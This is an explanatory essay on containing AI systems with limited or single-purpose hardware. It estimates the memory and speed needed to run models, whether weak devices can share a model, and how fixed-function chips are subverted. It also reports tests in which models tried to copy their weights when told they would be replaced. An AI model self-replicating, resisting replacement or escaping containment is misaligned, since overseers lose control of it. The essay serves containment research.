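# Whether limited or single-purpose processors can keep an AI system from spreading

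## What does it mean to contain an AI system by limiting hardware?

AI containment is the practice of keeping an AI system inside the machines its operators chose, so that it cannot break into other computers, copy itself to them or tamper with whatever monitors it. Most containment measures are software, such as firewalls, permissions and sandboxes, which cut a program off from the rest of the computer. Hardware containment relies on limits to what a machine can physically compute. A large AI model needs a great deal of memory and arithmetic. Most of the world's processors, such as those in routers, thermostats, cars and cheap laptops, offer little of either, and many do a single job. If an AI system cannot run on such machines, perhaps it cannot spread to them, and a network of them would contain it even where the software has security flaws.

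Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, searched a public database of security flaws for common sandboxing products and found that every major one they looked at had had a critical flaw within the previous two years. An attacker can exploit a flaw in software until someone patches it, but can't overcome a shortage of memory with a cleverly built input, because no input can add more memory.

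### The idea at its strongest

A program can spread only to machines that can run it. That is nearly true by definition, so the argument for containing an AI system by limiting hardware depends on a second premise, that large models need uncommon machines.

The hardware used in recent experiments gives some support to the idea that limited processors can contain an AI system. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, ran a model of 122 billion parameters on two H100 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and models about a quarter of that size on a single A100 with 80 gigabytes. These are data-centre processors, far more powerful than anything in a thermostat. The leading commercial models need even more computing power. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a test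 worm, a program that spreads copies of itself through a network, and wanted it to carry its own AI model. They ruled out the leading models from the start because malware that has to work without a model provider cannot bring that much computing power with it.

*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) considers the extreme case, in which an AI runs on the world's biggest supercomputer and could not leak because no other machine can hold it. Turchin's example is Summit, which has 3 exaflops of deep-learning performance, or three billion billion operations a second. He notes that the AI might compress itself into a smaller program, though he expects this to take time and perhaps to be visible from outside. He also notes that an unusual computer makes leaking harder but not impossible, because all computers can in principle run one another's programs. The approach therefore depends on the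 model staying large and on unusual machines staying incompatible with others, neither of which is certain.

### The parts of an AI system

"Running an AI" covers several jobs, and they place very different demands on a machine.

Training a model produces a file of learned numbers called the model weights. Anyone with the weights and a suitable machine can run the model, and anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Running a trained model is called inference. It consists mostly of repeatedly multiplying the input by the weights to produce the output piece by piece. Accelerators are chips built for this arithmetic, such as a GPU (graphics processor) or an NPU (neural processor). Developers can shrink a model by quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits but lowers the model's quality somewhat.

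A language model by itself only turns text into text. To do anything else, it needs a harness, the ordinary software that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. The model and its harness together make an agent, and any computer that runs part of the system is a host. In a typical step, the harness combines the task, the notes and the latest results into one long input. The accelerator runs the model on that input, and the output might contain a command to list the files in a folder. The harness passes the command to the host's ordinary processor, the CPU, which executes it. The harness then includes the result in the next input, and the cycle repeats.

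*Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) describes the same division in commercial systems, with routing, retrieval, tool use and checks on the CPU and inference on the GPU. The CPU's share of the running time can be large. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, timed a coding agent on two machines. On the machine with the slower GPU, running the agent's shell commands and Python code took 25 to 38 per cent of the total time, depending on the set of tasks. On the machine with the faster GPU, where inference finished sooner, running them took up to 65 per cent.

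Containment depends mainly on which part of an AI system interacts with the outside world. Files and network connections are opened by a program that can run on an ordinary processor without an accelerator. The model that needs the accelerator only outputs text, and it can run on a separate machine from that program.

### Three meanings of "spreading"

The most demanding kind of spreading is self-replication, in which an AI system sets up a working copy of itself on another machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines it as deploying a complete, functional replica (weights, application code and runtime environment) without human supervision. Air and colleagues define it similarly and count an attempt as successful only if the new copy answers requests. The receiving machine therefore needs enough memory and a fast enough chip to run the model. The copy runs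 independently, so it keeps working if the original is switched off.

A model that a company serves only over the internet has no access to its own weights, so when Air and colleagues tested such models, they had the models install a copy of a different, open-weight model on the target. Whether this counts as an AI spreading itself depends partly on how the term is defined, but the target's owner has an unwanted agent on the machine either way.

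An agent can also put only its harness on the new machine and use a model that runs elsewhere, which is called remote inference. The worm that Guan and colleagues built does this on machines with little computing power. These machines extend the worm's reach and send their requests to captured machines that have GPUs. Each one needs a network connection and room for an ordinary program. Unlike a full copy, the harness loses access to the model as soon as somebody cuts the connection.

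An AI system needs the least hardware to spread when it only leaves ordinary code behind, such as a script, a back door or a scheduled task. Once in place, this code runs without the model, on any hardware that can run conventional malware. Babcock and colleagues feared that an advanced AI might leave dormant copies of itself in device firmware, the small built-in software that starts and controls a device. The memory that holds firmware is usually far too small for a large model, so a more realistic risk is a small program that waits there and later fetches something bigger.

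In its strong form, the hardware argument applies only to self-replication. Limiting hardware doesn't protect against remote inference or leftover code, either of which can badly harm a network. It also doesn't prevent what Air and colleagues describe as a self-propagating prompt, a piece of text that makes each AI-powered application that receives it pass it on to others. Such a prompt needs no new hardware because every application it affects already uses a model.

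### Limits of quantity and limits of kind

A hardware limit is a limit on what a machine can compute that comes from its physical design rather than from a setting or a permission. There are two kinds of hardware limit, which people often conflate.

A low-capability processor has too little memory, bandwidth (the rate at which data moves between memory and the arithmetic units) or speed to run a given model at a useful pace. Whether a processor counts as low-capability depends on the model, since a laptop may be inadequate for a model with 122 billion parameters but run one with one billion easily. It also depends on how long the user is willing to wait, because a slow chip delays the output but does not necessarily prevent it.

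A single-purpose processor is designed to do one job, with a program that is fixed or hard to change. This design limits the kind of computation the processor can do, so a chip that only decodes video may perform an enormous number of operations per second and still be useless for running a language model.

Turchin objects that running an AI on a special computer incompatible with ordinary PCs is weak protection, since one computer can emulate another. His objection applies to limits on the kind of hardware, and it rests on an old result in the theory of computation about universal machines. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) defines a universal machine as one that takes a description of any other machine, together with that machine's input, and produces the same result the other machine would.

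The inference is sound within the theory, but the theory assumes unlimited memory and doesn't address speed. Emulating an unfamiliar chip takes extra time and memory. If a processor accepts new programs, its design therefore tends to limit how fast the model runs and whether it fits, even though the model could run there in principle. Only a chip whose program nobody can change could rule the model out entirely, and that depends on how firmly the design prevents changes. Turchin mentions an intermediate design, the Harvard architecture, which keeps programs and data in physically separate memories so that incoming data can't easily become a program. He thinks a determined AI might still move data from one memory to the other, though slowly and visibly.

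### Where a limit can go

The most obvious way to limit hardware is to restrict the machines that the AI system can reach. The owner of a network can fill it with weak or fixed-function devices and keep powerful computers off it. Turchin describes the opposite condition as a hardware overhang, in which spare computing power is available for an AI to buy or steal. However, the owner cannot control computers outside the network that anyone can rent.

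Developers can also build a limit into the model itself. Turchin suggests making the program deliberately huge, petabytes in size, so that a leak would take a long time and show up in network traffic. He concedes that GPT-3, by his account the most powerful model of 2020, is small enough to leak over a mobile connection or on a flash drive. He puts its size at 175 gigabytes, assuming one byte for each of its 175 billion parameters. A petabyte is nearly six thousand times larger. Another approach is hardware locking, in which developers alter a model so that it works properly only on chosen hardware.

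Limits can also apply to the chip that the AI system itself runs on. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, contrast two ways of restricting it. Export controls and similar rules set a limit in advance, and a chip with a low enough limit cannot run a leading model for anyone, including honest users. Throttling cuts a chip's resources while it runs, so the model slows down only when somebody has a reason to slow it. Older proposals to restrict an AI's memory and speed would also limit the hardware it runs on.

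Last, one or more governments could limit all hardware in the world, and some writers have tried to estimate how powerful a computer could safely be.

Different people have to carry out these measures. A network owner can limit the machines at one site within days. Developers have to lock their own models, and chipmakers have to throttle processors. A worldwide limit needs something like a treaty.

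### What "compromised" covers

Which of these places matters depends on how the AI system has been compromised. A system is compromised if an attacker has taken it over, altered it or stolen it, or if it acts against its operators of its own accord.

An attacker can take over an agent by planting instructions in something it will read. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes scanning tool outputs and messages between agents for such hidden commands. Limiting hardware doesn't prevent this kind of attack, because the model is unchanged and stays on hardware that can already run it. Nor does it usually stop an attacker who alters the weights, since the altered model is usually as big as the original and needs the same machine.

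If someone steals an AI system's weights, the thief chooses the hardware they run on, so restrictions on the owner's network or chips no longer matter. Turchin names both employees and foreign spies as possible thieves. Only a lock inside the model or a limit on the world's hardware could still hinder them.

An AI system may also work against its operators without any attacker. Ma and Forzani treat such a system as an insider threat, since an agent needs broad permissions to be useful and can misuse them. Their threat model covers an AI, a human attacker or both together, and assumes that neither can alter the chip's circuits. Air and colleagues likewise separate AI worms that people release on purpose from agents that replicate on their own initiative, and they distinguish the propensity to replicate from the capability. Hardware limits act only on capability, so they work the same way whatever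 the motive. This is an advantage because an AI system's goals are hard to establish.

### Hardware as one of four limiting factors

An informal argument, which its proponent offers as exploratory, lists four things that limit an AI system: its hardware, the data it has seen, its means of affecting the physical world, and its optimisation algorithm, meaning whatever drives it to pursue one outcome over another. To limit the hardware, the proponent suggests giving the AI little processing power or storage, scanning its memory and deleting whatever the operators do not recognise, and splitting it across physical modules and wiping each of them regularly. The proponent assumes that it is trivial to build a computer too weak to escape and destroy the world, but not trivial to ensure that nobody else builds a stronger one. The proponent ultimately dismisses hardware and data limits as unrealistic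 because people will not accept them, and sees more hope in watching what AI systems physically do and keeping them off the internet.

The trivial half of that stipulation is true but not very helpful. A pocket calculator satisfies it, and the argument leaves open whether a computer weak enough to be safe would be useful. The other half is a serious objection to relying on hardware limits to protect everybody. It has less force against a hospital or a power company that wants to keep one AI system out of its own equipment, since the owner chooses that equipment and need not control anyone else's. The argument about the algorithm depends on most optimisers never developing an aim of self-preservation, which now looks like a less safe assumption. Air and colleagues cite tests from 2024 in which leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to outside servers when told that they would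 be replaced.

### The older work on confinement

The idea of confining an AI goes back at least to Eric Drexler, who suggested in 1986 that people confine smarter-than-human machines and study their outputs. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers proposed a "leakproof" singularity, with AI systems restricted to simulated worlds until their tendencies were clear. Yampolskiy responded in *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) by defining the AI confinement problem and proposing a protocol that he hoped might delay harm from AI. In a later essay, *The AI containment problem*, he called sealed hardware a common theme of the field and doubted that secure confinement can last. Nick Bostrom's 2014 list of control methods, which Alfonseca and colleagues tabulate, separates "boxing" (cutting the AI off) from "stunting" (running it on inferior hardware or feeding it inferior data). Babcock, Kramar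 and Yampolskiy set out containment guidelines in *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) and expanded them in 2017. The 2017 version treats boxing, containment and confinement as the same thing and grades measures by how much they burden research. Light containment, such as firewalls and sandboxes, is convenient, while heavy containment might withstand a superintelligence but severely hinders research. Specialised hardware falls in the middle, among measures that careful developers could reasonably adopt. They regard containment as a way to test AI systems while better safeguards are developed, not as a substitute for those safeguards. Most of this work concerns sealing the AI's own machine; surrounding a connected AI with machines it cannot use has been explored less.

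Alfonseca and colleagues argue that total containment is impossible in principle, but their proof covers only containment that depends on predicting what programs will do, and it assumes an AI that can simulate a universal machine, which has unlimited memory. Suppose a checker could tell, for any program and any input, whether running the program would harm people. Now write a program that carries out some arbitrary computation and then, if the computation finishes, does something harmful. Checking this program would reveal whether the computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine that, so the checker cannot exist. A hardware limit doesn't need such a checker, because it restricts every program the machine could run, harmful or not. Whether it stops a particular model depends on how much memory and arithmetic that model needs.

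## How much hardware does a language model need, and can weak machines share the load?

To run a language model, a machine mainly needs enough memory to hold all the weights and enough bandwidth to read many of them again for every piece of text it produces. Simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of both.

### Memory for the weights

The weights take up this much space:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

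Developers commonly publish models at 16 bits per weight, so a model with 27 billion weights takes 54 GB. Quantised to 4 bits, the same model takes 13.5 GB, and a model with a trillion weights takes about 500 GB. Many microcontrollers (the small, cheap one-chip computers inside thermostats and smart plugs) have 512 KiB of working memory, which holds about a million 4-bit weights if nothing else uses the space.

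The formula can be checked against Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters. eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo* lists the download at 2.22 TB for the 16-bit version, 1.17 TB for 8 bits and 626 GB for 4 bits. The formula gives 2.2 TB, 1.1 TB and 550 GB, which is almost exact at 16 bits and about 12 per cent too low at 4. Quantised files are larger than the formula predicts because they also store scaling factors. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values, so the software groups the weights into small blocks and stores a scaling factor for each block that records how far apart those values lie. Ngo (2026), in *te-comp*, uses blocks of 32 weights, which brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Ergo's 4-bit file uses about 4.6.

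Quantisation takes little computation compared with training. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes GPTQ, a method that compresses weights to three or four bits with little loss of accuracy and can process a 175-billion-parameter model in a few GPU-hours. Anyone who holds the full-size weights can therefore shrink them in an afternoon on a good machine. A network owner estimating what would fit on the equipment should assume 4 bits per weight, whatever size the developer published.

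### Memory for the text

Weights are only part of the load. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes sets of numbers, known as keys and values, that it needs again for every later token. The software keeps them in a store called the KV cache so that it does not have to recompute them. Patel and Singh give its size, which for one text is:

cache in bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number

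The 2 accounts for the cache holding both keys and values. Layers are the successive stages of the model, key-value heads are the parallel sets of keys and values within a layer, and head size is how many numbers each set contains. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, uses Qwen-2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 4 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token adds about 57 kilobytes to the cache. A text of 8,192 tokens needs 0.47 GB, which is small compared with the model's 15.2 GB of weights.

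Other models need far more memory. According to *PackKV* (2025), the 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama needs 14 GB for its weights and 50 GB of cache for 100,000 tokens. Newer designs shrink the cache by letting several parts of a layer share one set of keys and values. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 does this, but by Patel and Singh's figures it would still need 17.2 GB of cache for 128,000 tokens, slightly more than the 16 GB its weights take up.

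This matters especially for agents, because the harness gives the model a long input at every step. A machine that can hold a model for a short conversation may run out of memory when the same model works as an agent. In the self-replication study by Air and colleagues, the 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 GB at 16 bits, which leaves only 26 GB on an 80 GB card for the cache and everything else. The 122-billion-parameter model would take 244 GB at 16 bits, but the study's two cards together held 160 GB, so it presumably ran at 8 bits or fewer.

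### Speed

Running a model has two phases with different bottlenecks. In the first, the chip processes the whole input at once. It can use each weight for many tokens after reading it, so the chip's arithmetic sets the pace. In the second, it generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each. When it serves only one user, it spends most of this phase waiting for data. This gives an upper limit:

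tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

To generate each token, the processor must read the weights in use plus the cache. With a short text, the 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits requires reading 13.5 GB per token. Memory that delivers 50 GB a second, as in a modest laptop, allows about 4 tokens a second. Storage that delivers 50 MB a second, such as a slow memory card, allows one token every 270 seconds.

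Chen tested how close real chips come to this limit by running three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four Nvidia data-centre cards. The slowest card, an L4 with 300 GB/s of bandwidth, reached about 81 per cent of the limit on the main test. An H100, with 3,350 GB/s, reached 27 per cent, partly because the computer's ordinary processor could not issue instructions fast enough to keep it busy. The H100 has eleven times the bandwidth of the L4 but was only about four times as fast, so for a single user, cheap hardware trails expensive hardware by less than the specifications suggest.

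Quantisation saves memory and should also speed up generation, since a 4-bit weight is a quarter of the size of a 16-bit one. The speedup depends on the software. Chen measured 62.3 milliseconds per token at 16 bits on the L4. At 4 bits, one program took 59.4 milliseconds, another took 45.2, and a third, better suited to that chip, took 17.4.

A long text slows generation because the chip must also read the cache for every token. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) calculates the effect for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a B200, a newer Nvidia data-centre chip. The limit is about 50 tokens a second with a 21 GB cache and falls to 36 with a cache four times that size.

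On a weak machine, the first phase can be the worse problem. Each token of input takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 54 billion operations for the 27-billion-parameter model. A processor that performs 100 billion operations a second would need an hour and a half to process an input of 10,000 tokens before producing any output. A harness can reduce this delay by keeping the cache from one step to the next, so the model processes only the new text.

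### Models that store more than they read

Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small routing component picks a few of them for each token. ABC Money's *Amazon launches Ergo, a 1.1 trillion-parameter open AI model* (2026) reports that Ergo uses 55 billion of its parameters for any one token. The hardware must therefore store the model's full 626 GB 4-bit file but read only about 31 GB of it per token.

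Patel and Singh point out that all the experts have to stay in memory, since the next token may need any of them, so the design needs more memory than an ordinary model of the same speed. But it needs much less bandwidth than an ordinary model of the same size. One of the smaller models that Air and colleagues tested has 35 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits it fills 17.5 GB but reads only 1.5 GB per token, so memory at 50 GB/s could in principle deliver 33 tokens a second, compared with 4 for the ordinary 27-billion-parameter model. A computer with plenty of slow, cheap memory is therefore a decent host for the 35-billion-parameter model but a poor one for the 27-billion-parameter model.

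### Which machines can run which models

The largest open-weight models of late 2026 have about a trillion parameters. The French developer Mistral published the weights of one in October (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026), and Ergo followed in December. Models for phones and other small devices typically stay under 10 billion parameters and rely on quantisation, according to *Sometimes painful but promising* (Abstreiter, Tarkoma and Morabito, 2025). The investor Tunguz says one of these, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, has 4 billion parameters and runs entirely on a phone.

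The table compares three sizes of model with six kinds of machine. The H100's bandwidth is the figure Chen uses. The microcontroller is an ESP32-S3 module, and its memory size comes from *Oído* (2026), a paper on speech recognition. The remaining figures are round numbers typical of each kind of machine. The speeds are upper limits for a short text, and the fastest chips fall furthest short of them.

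| Machine | Memory | Bandwidth | 4 billion parameters (2 GB at 4 bits) | 27 billion parameters (13.5 GB at 4 bits) | Machines needed to hold Ergo (626 GB at 4 bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre GPU (H100) | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 1,700 tokens/s | 250 tokens/s | 8 |
| Gaming GPU | 24 GB | 1,000 GB/s | 500 tokens/s | 74 tokens/s | 27 |
| Modest laptop | 16 GB | 50 GB/s | 25 tokens/s | 4 tokens/s, barely fits | 40 |
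| Phone | 12 GB | 60 GB/s | 30 tokens/s | does not fit | 53 |
| Single-board computer | 8 GB | 15 GB/s | 8 tokens/s | does not fit | 79 |
| Microcontroller (ESP32-S3) | 8 MB, plus 16 MB of flash storage | about 0.05 GB/s | does not fit | does not fit | about 39,000, using flash |

The last column leaves no room for the cache or an operating system, so real numbers would be higher. An H100 has about seven times the memory of the phone, while the phone has 500 times as much as the microcontroller's memory and flash combined. People might call both thermostats and old laptops "limited hardware", but a network of thermostats has far less memory than a network of the same number of old laptops. The hardware needed for a given level of ability also shrinks over time, because developers keep fitting that ability into smaller models.

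### A slow machine can compute the same answer

"Does not fit" in the table means that the model does not fit in memory. The machine may still be able to run it.

To produce a token, a processor works through a long, fixed list of multiplications and additions. It never needs all the weights at once, so it can fetch a few from storage, multiply them by the current values, add the results to a running total, discard the weights and fetch the next few. Working memory has to hold only the intermediate results and the part of the cache in use. If the processor performs the same operations in the same order as a GPU, it gets the same answer. A processor with too little memory to hold the weights takes longer, because storage is much slower than memory.

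The time needed depends on how fast the storage is. At 50 MB/s and 270 seconds a token, the 27-billion-parameter model would take about 312 days to produce 100,000 tokens, a plausible amount for a long agent task. A solid-state drive that reads 2 GB a second cuts the time per token to about 7 seconds. With the same drive, the mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion active parameters would need less than one second per token and could finish its 100,000 tokens in about 21 hours, if the processor can keep up. TechRadar's *The next age of LLMs?* notes that people already run very large models from storage, usually at seconds or minutes per token. A lack of memory is therefore a weaker barrier than it seems on an office computer with an ordinary drive.

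The weights don't have to be stored on the machine that runs the model. A device could fetch them from a file server for each token, though over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the 27-billion-parameter model would take 18 minutes per token. This is impractical, but it means that a device with a network connection and a changeable program has no absolute limit on the size of the model it can run.

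This principle holds even for a calculator chip from 1971. *Linux/4004* describes how Grinberg started the Linux operating system on an Intel 4004, which handles four bits at a time and lacks even the basic logical operations AND and OR. Linux does not support such a chip, so Grinberg wrote a program for it that imitates a later and much more capable processor, the 32-bit MIPS, and ran Linux on the imitation. Startup took 4.76 days. The 4004 carried out about 90,640 instructions a second, but it needed some 1,200 of them to imitate one MIPS instruction, so the imitated processor managed about 75 a second. One second on the imitated processor's clock took nearly four hours of real time. Tom's Hardware's *Linux takes 4.76 days to boot on an ancient Intel 4004 CPU* reports that a simple listing of files took 16 hours.

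Maxfield, in *Linux boots on an Intel 4004*, sees Grinberg's project as a practical demonstration of the theory of universal machines. That theory assumes enough memory, which Grinberg had to add. His board had 440 bytes of the chip's native memory, so he attached modern memory chips and a memory card and wrote code to access them. A compromised AI system inside a thermostat cannot solder extra memory to the circuit board, so it would have to reach storage over the network or work with the memory already there.

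A language model would also need far more computation than Linux. At 75 instructions a second, and with the generous assumption of one instruction per weight, the imitated processor would take more than eleven years to produce one token from a 27-billion-parameter model. The model could run in theory, but it would be too slow to be useful to anyone, including an AI system trying to escape. A limit on speed can therefore protect a network if it makes the model too slow for whatever the AI system is trying to do. One second per token may not be slow enough.

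### What tiny chips have actually run

Hobbyists and engineers have also built models small enough for tiny machines. A programmer known as gizmo64k wrote one for the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer with a 1 MHz processor. AIToolly (2026) describes it as a transformer, the same basic design as today's leading models, with about 25,000 8-bit parameters. It fits on a floppy disk and takes about 60 seconds per token. In *Soul Player C64* (2026), a forum thread that adunk started, one commenter says that the model will produce broken sentences and is meant to show the architecture working. Another suspects that a much simpler statistical method would predict text better at that size.

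Modern microcontrollers do better. Ngo put a model with 8.3 million parameters on a 160 MHz chip with 512 KB of working memory and 4 MB of flash, the slower permanent storage where such chips keep their programs. The model comes from TinyStories, a project that trains small models on simple children's stories, and it generates about one token a second on this chip. To make it fit, Ngo stored the weights and the cache in about 4 bits per number and cut the vocabulary from 50,257 tokens to 14,632. The finished program fills 3.62 of the 4 MB of flash.

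The esp32-ai project went further on an ESP32-S3, a chip that TechRadar prices at about 10 dollars. Its model has 28.9 million parameters and generates nearly 10 tokens a second. About 25 million of those parameters sit in a large lookup table in flash, and the chip reads only a few rows, about 450 bytes, for each token. A mixture-of-experts model likewise reads only some of its weights for each token. The transformer layers have only 556,000 parameters, and the output stage, which scores every possible next token, uses about 2.4 million more. Memory bandwidth still limits the speed of the output stage, as it does on a data-centre GPU.

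According to its developer, the esp32-ai model continues a story using the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old. It cannot answer questions, follow instructions or hold a conversation. It works with at most 256 tokens of text at a time, which an agent's instructions and tool descriptions alone would usually exceed. None of these three models could plan an attack or operate a computer, so although the demonstrations show that transformers can run on tiny chips, they don't show that a capable AI system can.

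Small chips can still be good at narrow tasks. *Oído* describes a speech recogniser with 13 million parameters that runs in real time on a $5 microcontroller. A compromised device with such a model could listen to a room and pass on what people say. What a weak machine can do therefore depends on the largest model that fits on it, and a model with a few million parameters can do one narrow job at most.

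### Splitting a model across machines

If a model is too large for one machine, several might share it. The usual method over slow connections is pipeline parallelism, in which the first machine stores the first few layers, the second stores the next few, and so on. The first machine runs its layers and sends the intermediate results to the second, which runs its own layers and sends its results to the next. The last machine produces a token and sends it back to the first, which starts work on the next token.

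Splitting a model into stages of consecutive layers suits scattered machines because each machine keeps its own share of the weights and cache and sends only intermediate results, as *Parallax* (2025) explains. *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026), which presents a system called BloomBee, puts the data sent between two stages at around 100 kilobytes, compared with gigabytes of weights. The main alternative divides the work within each layer, which is too slow over the internet because all the machines have to exchange results several times per layer.

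Network delay is harder to avoid than data volume. Each token depends on the previous one, so the machines cannot start on the next token until the current one has passed through the whole chain. For a chain of similar machines:

time per token ≈ bytes read per token ÷ bandwidth of one machine + number of machines × delay per hop

The first term doesn't shrink as the chain grows, because the machines work one at a time, even though each reads a smaller share of the weights. Splitting a model therefore provides more memory, but a single text is generated no faster, and possibly slower.

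If a model is split across 20 machines with a delay of 50 milliseconds per hop, which is plausible for computers spread across a continent, the delays alone add one second per token, or about 28 hours for 100,000 tokens. Ergo could run on 40 office computers, each with 16 GB of spare memory and a memory bandwidth of 50 GB/s, if its layers divide evenly among them. Reading the active weights would take about 0.6 seconds per token, and the same delay per hop would add 2 seconds, so 100,000 tokens would take about three days. If the 40 computers were in one building, where a hop takes perhaps a millisecond, the delays would be negligible and the job would take less than a day.

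The local case is more worrying for containment. Even if a site's owner bans powerful computers, 40 ordinary PCs on a fast network are enough to run a trillion-parameter model at about 1.5 tokens a second. The AI system would still need to control all 40 PCs and move 626 GB between them, without anyone questioning why they had all become slow.

### Measured speeds

Petals, a system from 2022, showed that such chains work in practice by running BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, on volunteers' GPUs over the internet. *Pre-Compiled Pipeline Shards for Distributed LLM Inference on Intel AI PC Fleets* (2026) puts its speed at roughly one token per second, the same as in the 20-machine example. Because Petals relied on GPUs, its result is weak evidence about what phones or routers could do.

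Later systems have improved on Petals. According to *Parallax*, Petals had no overall scheduler to decide which machines should handle which requests. Parallax adds one and cuts the delay of the slowest one per cent of requests by up to a factor of 2.6 compared with other decentralised systems. The Intel work uses more ordinary hardware, the graphics units built into PC processors, and prepares each machine's share of the model in advance. It includes no direct comparison with Petals or Parallax, because those run on Nvidia GPUs, so these results don't show how much speed a chain loses when it moves from gaming cards to office PCs.

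A chain can make up for some of the delay by working on several texts at once, with each machine handling one text while its neighbours handle others. MDI-LLM, a system for small devices, did this on three Jetson boards (small computers with built-in GPUs) and produced more text per second with each board it added. Each text still arrives slowly. BloomBee's developers accept this and aim for high total output on work that nobody is waiting for. An AI system could benefit in the same way if it had many separate tasks, but not if it had to react to a defender.

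The other technique, speculative decoding, does speed up a single text. A small model on one machine predicts several tokens ahead, and the large model checks them all in one pass through the chain. If the large model accepts four tokens per pass on average, the network delay falls from 28 hours to seven.

### How small the pieces can be

A chain of layers needs machines that can each hold at least one layer. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Chen measured, one layer takes about 470 MB at 16 bits, or roughly 120 MB at 4 bits. An ESP32-S3 has only 16 MB of flash, so several microcontrollers would have to share every layer and exchange results many times per token, which is the heavy communication that a pipeline avoids. The 39,000 microcontrollers in the table together have enough storage for Ergo, but they could not run it as a simple chain. Even if communication were instant, reading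 31 GB at 50 MB/s would take over ten minutes per token.

Long chains also fail more often. If each machine is available 99 per cent of the time and failures are independent, a 20-machine chain is fully working about 82 per cent of the time, and a 40-machine chain about 67 per cent. When a machine drops out, the chain stops until another machine loads its weights and rebuilds its part of the cache. Spare copies of each machine's share of the model help, but they use more memory. People switch laptops off and carry phones out of range, so a chain of captured personal devices would break more often than a chain of servers.

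A defender can use that fragility, because isolating one or two machines stalls the whole model, while an independent copy on a single server would keep running. An attacker with access to even one capable computer has little reason to build such a chain, because the weak machines can send their requests to that computer instead. For an owner who wants no working model anywhere on a site, the risk depends on the total spare memory of all the machines that can reach each other quickly. An overlooked gaming PC adds more to that total than a thousand thermostats do.

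## Can a single-purpose processor be made to run something else?

The estimates so far assume that whoever controls a machine can choose what it runs, as with a laptop. A thermostat or a voting machine is built for one task, and if nobody can make it run other software, no model can run on it, however much memory and speed it has. Whether that protection is real depends on what prevents the device from running other software, and this varies widely among products called single-purpose.

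### What keeps a device to one job

Some chips have no program. Their transistors form a circuit that performs one operation, such as decoding video or copying data from one memory to another, on whatever data it receives. Anyone who wanted a different job done would have to replace the chip or find a way to build the new job out of the operation it already performs.

Other devices contain an ordinary processor that runs a program stored in read-only memory (ROM), which the processor cannot write to. Changing the program normally requires replacing the ROM chip, so an intruder has to open the case.

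Most small electronics now use a microcontroller with rewritable firmware. Manufacturers want to fix mistakes after the sale, so they include a bootloader, a small program that installs new firmware. An intruder can install their own code if the bootloader accepts it, or if a flaw elsewhere in the software lets them run the bootloader's installation routine. Either can happen over a network.

Some devices sold for a single purpose, such as games consoles and smart televisions, contain a general processor with plenty of memory. The only restriction on it is a software lock, usually a check that each program carries the maker's digital signature. Someone who finds a flaw in the check or steals the signing key can use the device as an ordinary computer. Anyone planning a network of limited hardware should therefore count such devices as ordinary computers from the start.

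### Separate memories for instructions and data

Most computers keep instructions and data in the same memory, a design called the von Neumann architecture. Both are stored as numbers, so the processor executes whatever it finds at the address of its next instruction. An intruder can exploit this by sending a message longer than the space the program has set aside for it. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the processor may then execute part of the message. *Self-propagating worms in wireless sensor networks* demonstrates the attack on small radio sensors that use this design, with a worm that takes over one node and then spreads hop by hop to the rest.

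The Harvard architecture, which Turchin considered as a barrier to AI, keeps instructions and data in separate memories. The processor never fetches instructions from data memory, so it cannot run code written there.

*Code Injection Attacks on Harvard-Architecture Devices* (Francillon and Castelluccia, 2008) describes two versions of the Harvard architecture. In a true Harvard machine, nobody can change the program without physical access to the memory. Manufacturers rarely build one because this is so inconvenient. Most chips have a modified Harvard design, in which a special instruction can write to program memory under certain conditions. On the chip studied in the paper, this instruction works only from within the bootloader.

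An intruder who cannot add instructions to a device may still be able to change the order in which the existing ones run. Return-oriented programming, a technique that the computer scientist Hovav Shacham described in 2007, combines fragments of the device's own program, each a few instructions long, to perform a computation that its programmer never wrote. The list of fragments to run is data, so it can be stored in data memory.

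Data can also act as a program if something on the device interprets it. WithSecure's *AVRop VM* demonstrates this on an Arduino Mega2560, a hobbyist board whose chip stores instructions and data in separate memories. After exploiting a vulnerable application, the experimenter built an emulator from fragments of the application's own code. The emulator then did different jobs depending on the data it received, so new behaviour required no new instructions.

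The distinction is even weaker for AI models, because a model's weights are data. If a device already has software for running neural networks, someone can give it a different model of the same design by changing only data.

### A voting machine and a network of sensors

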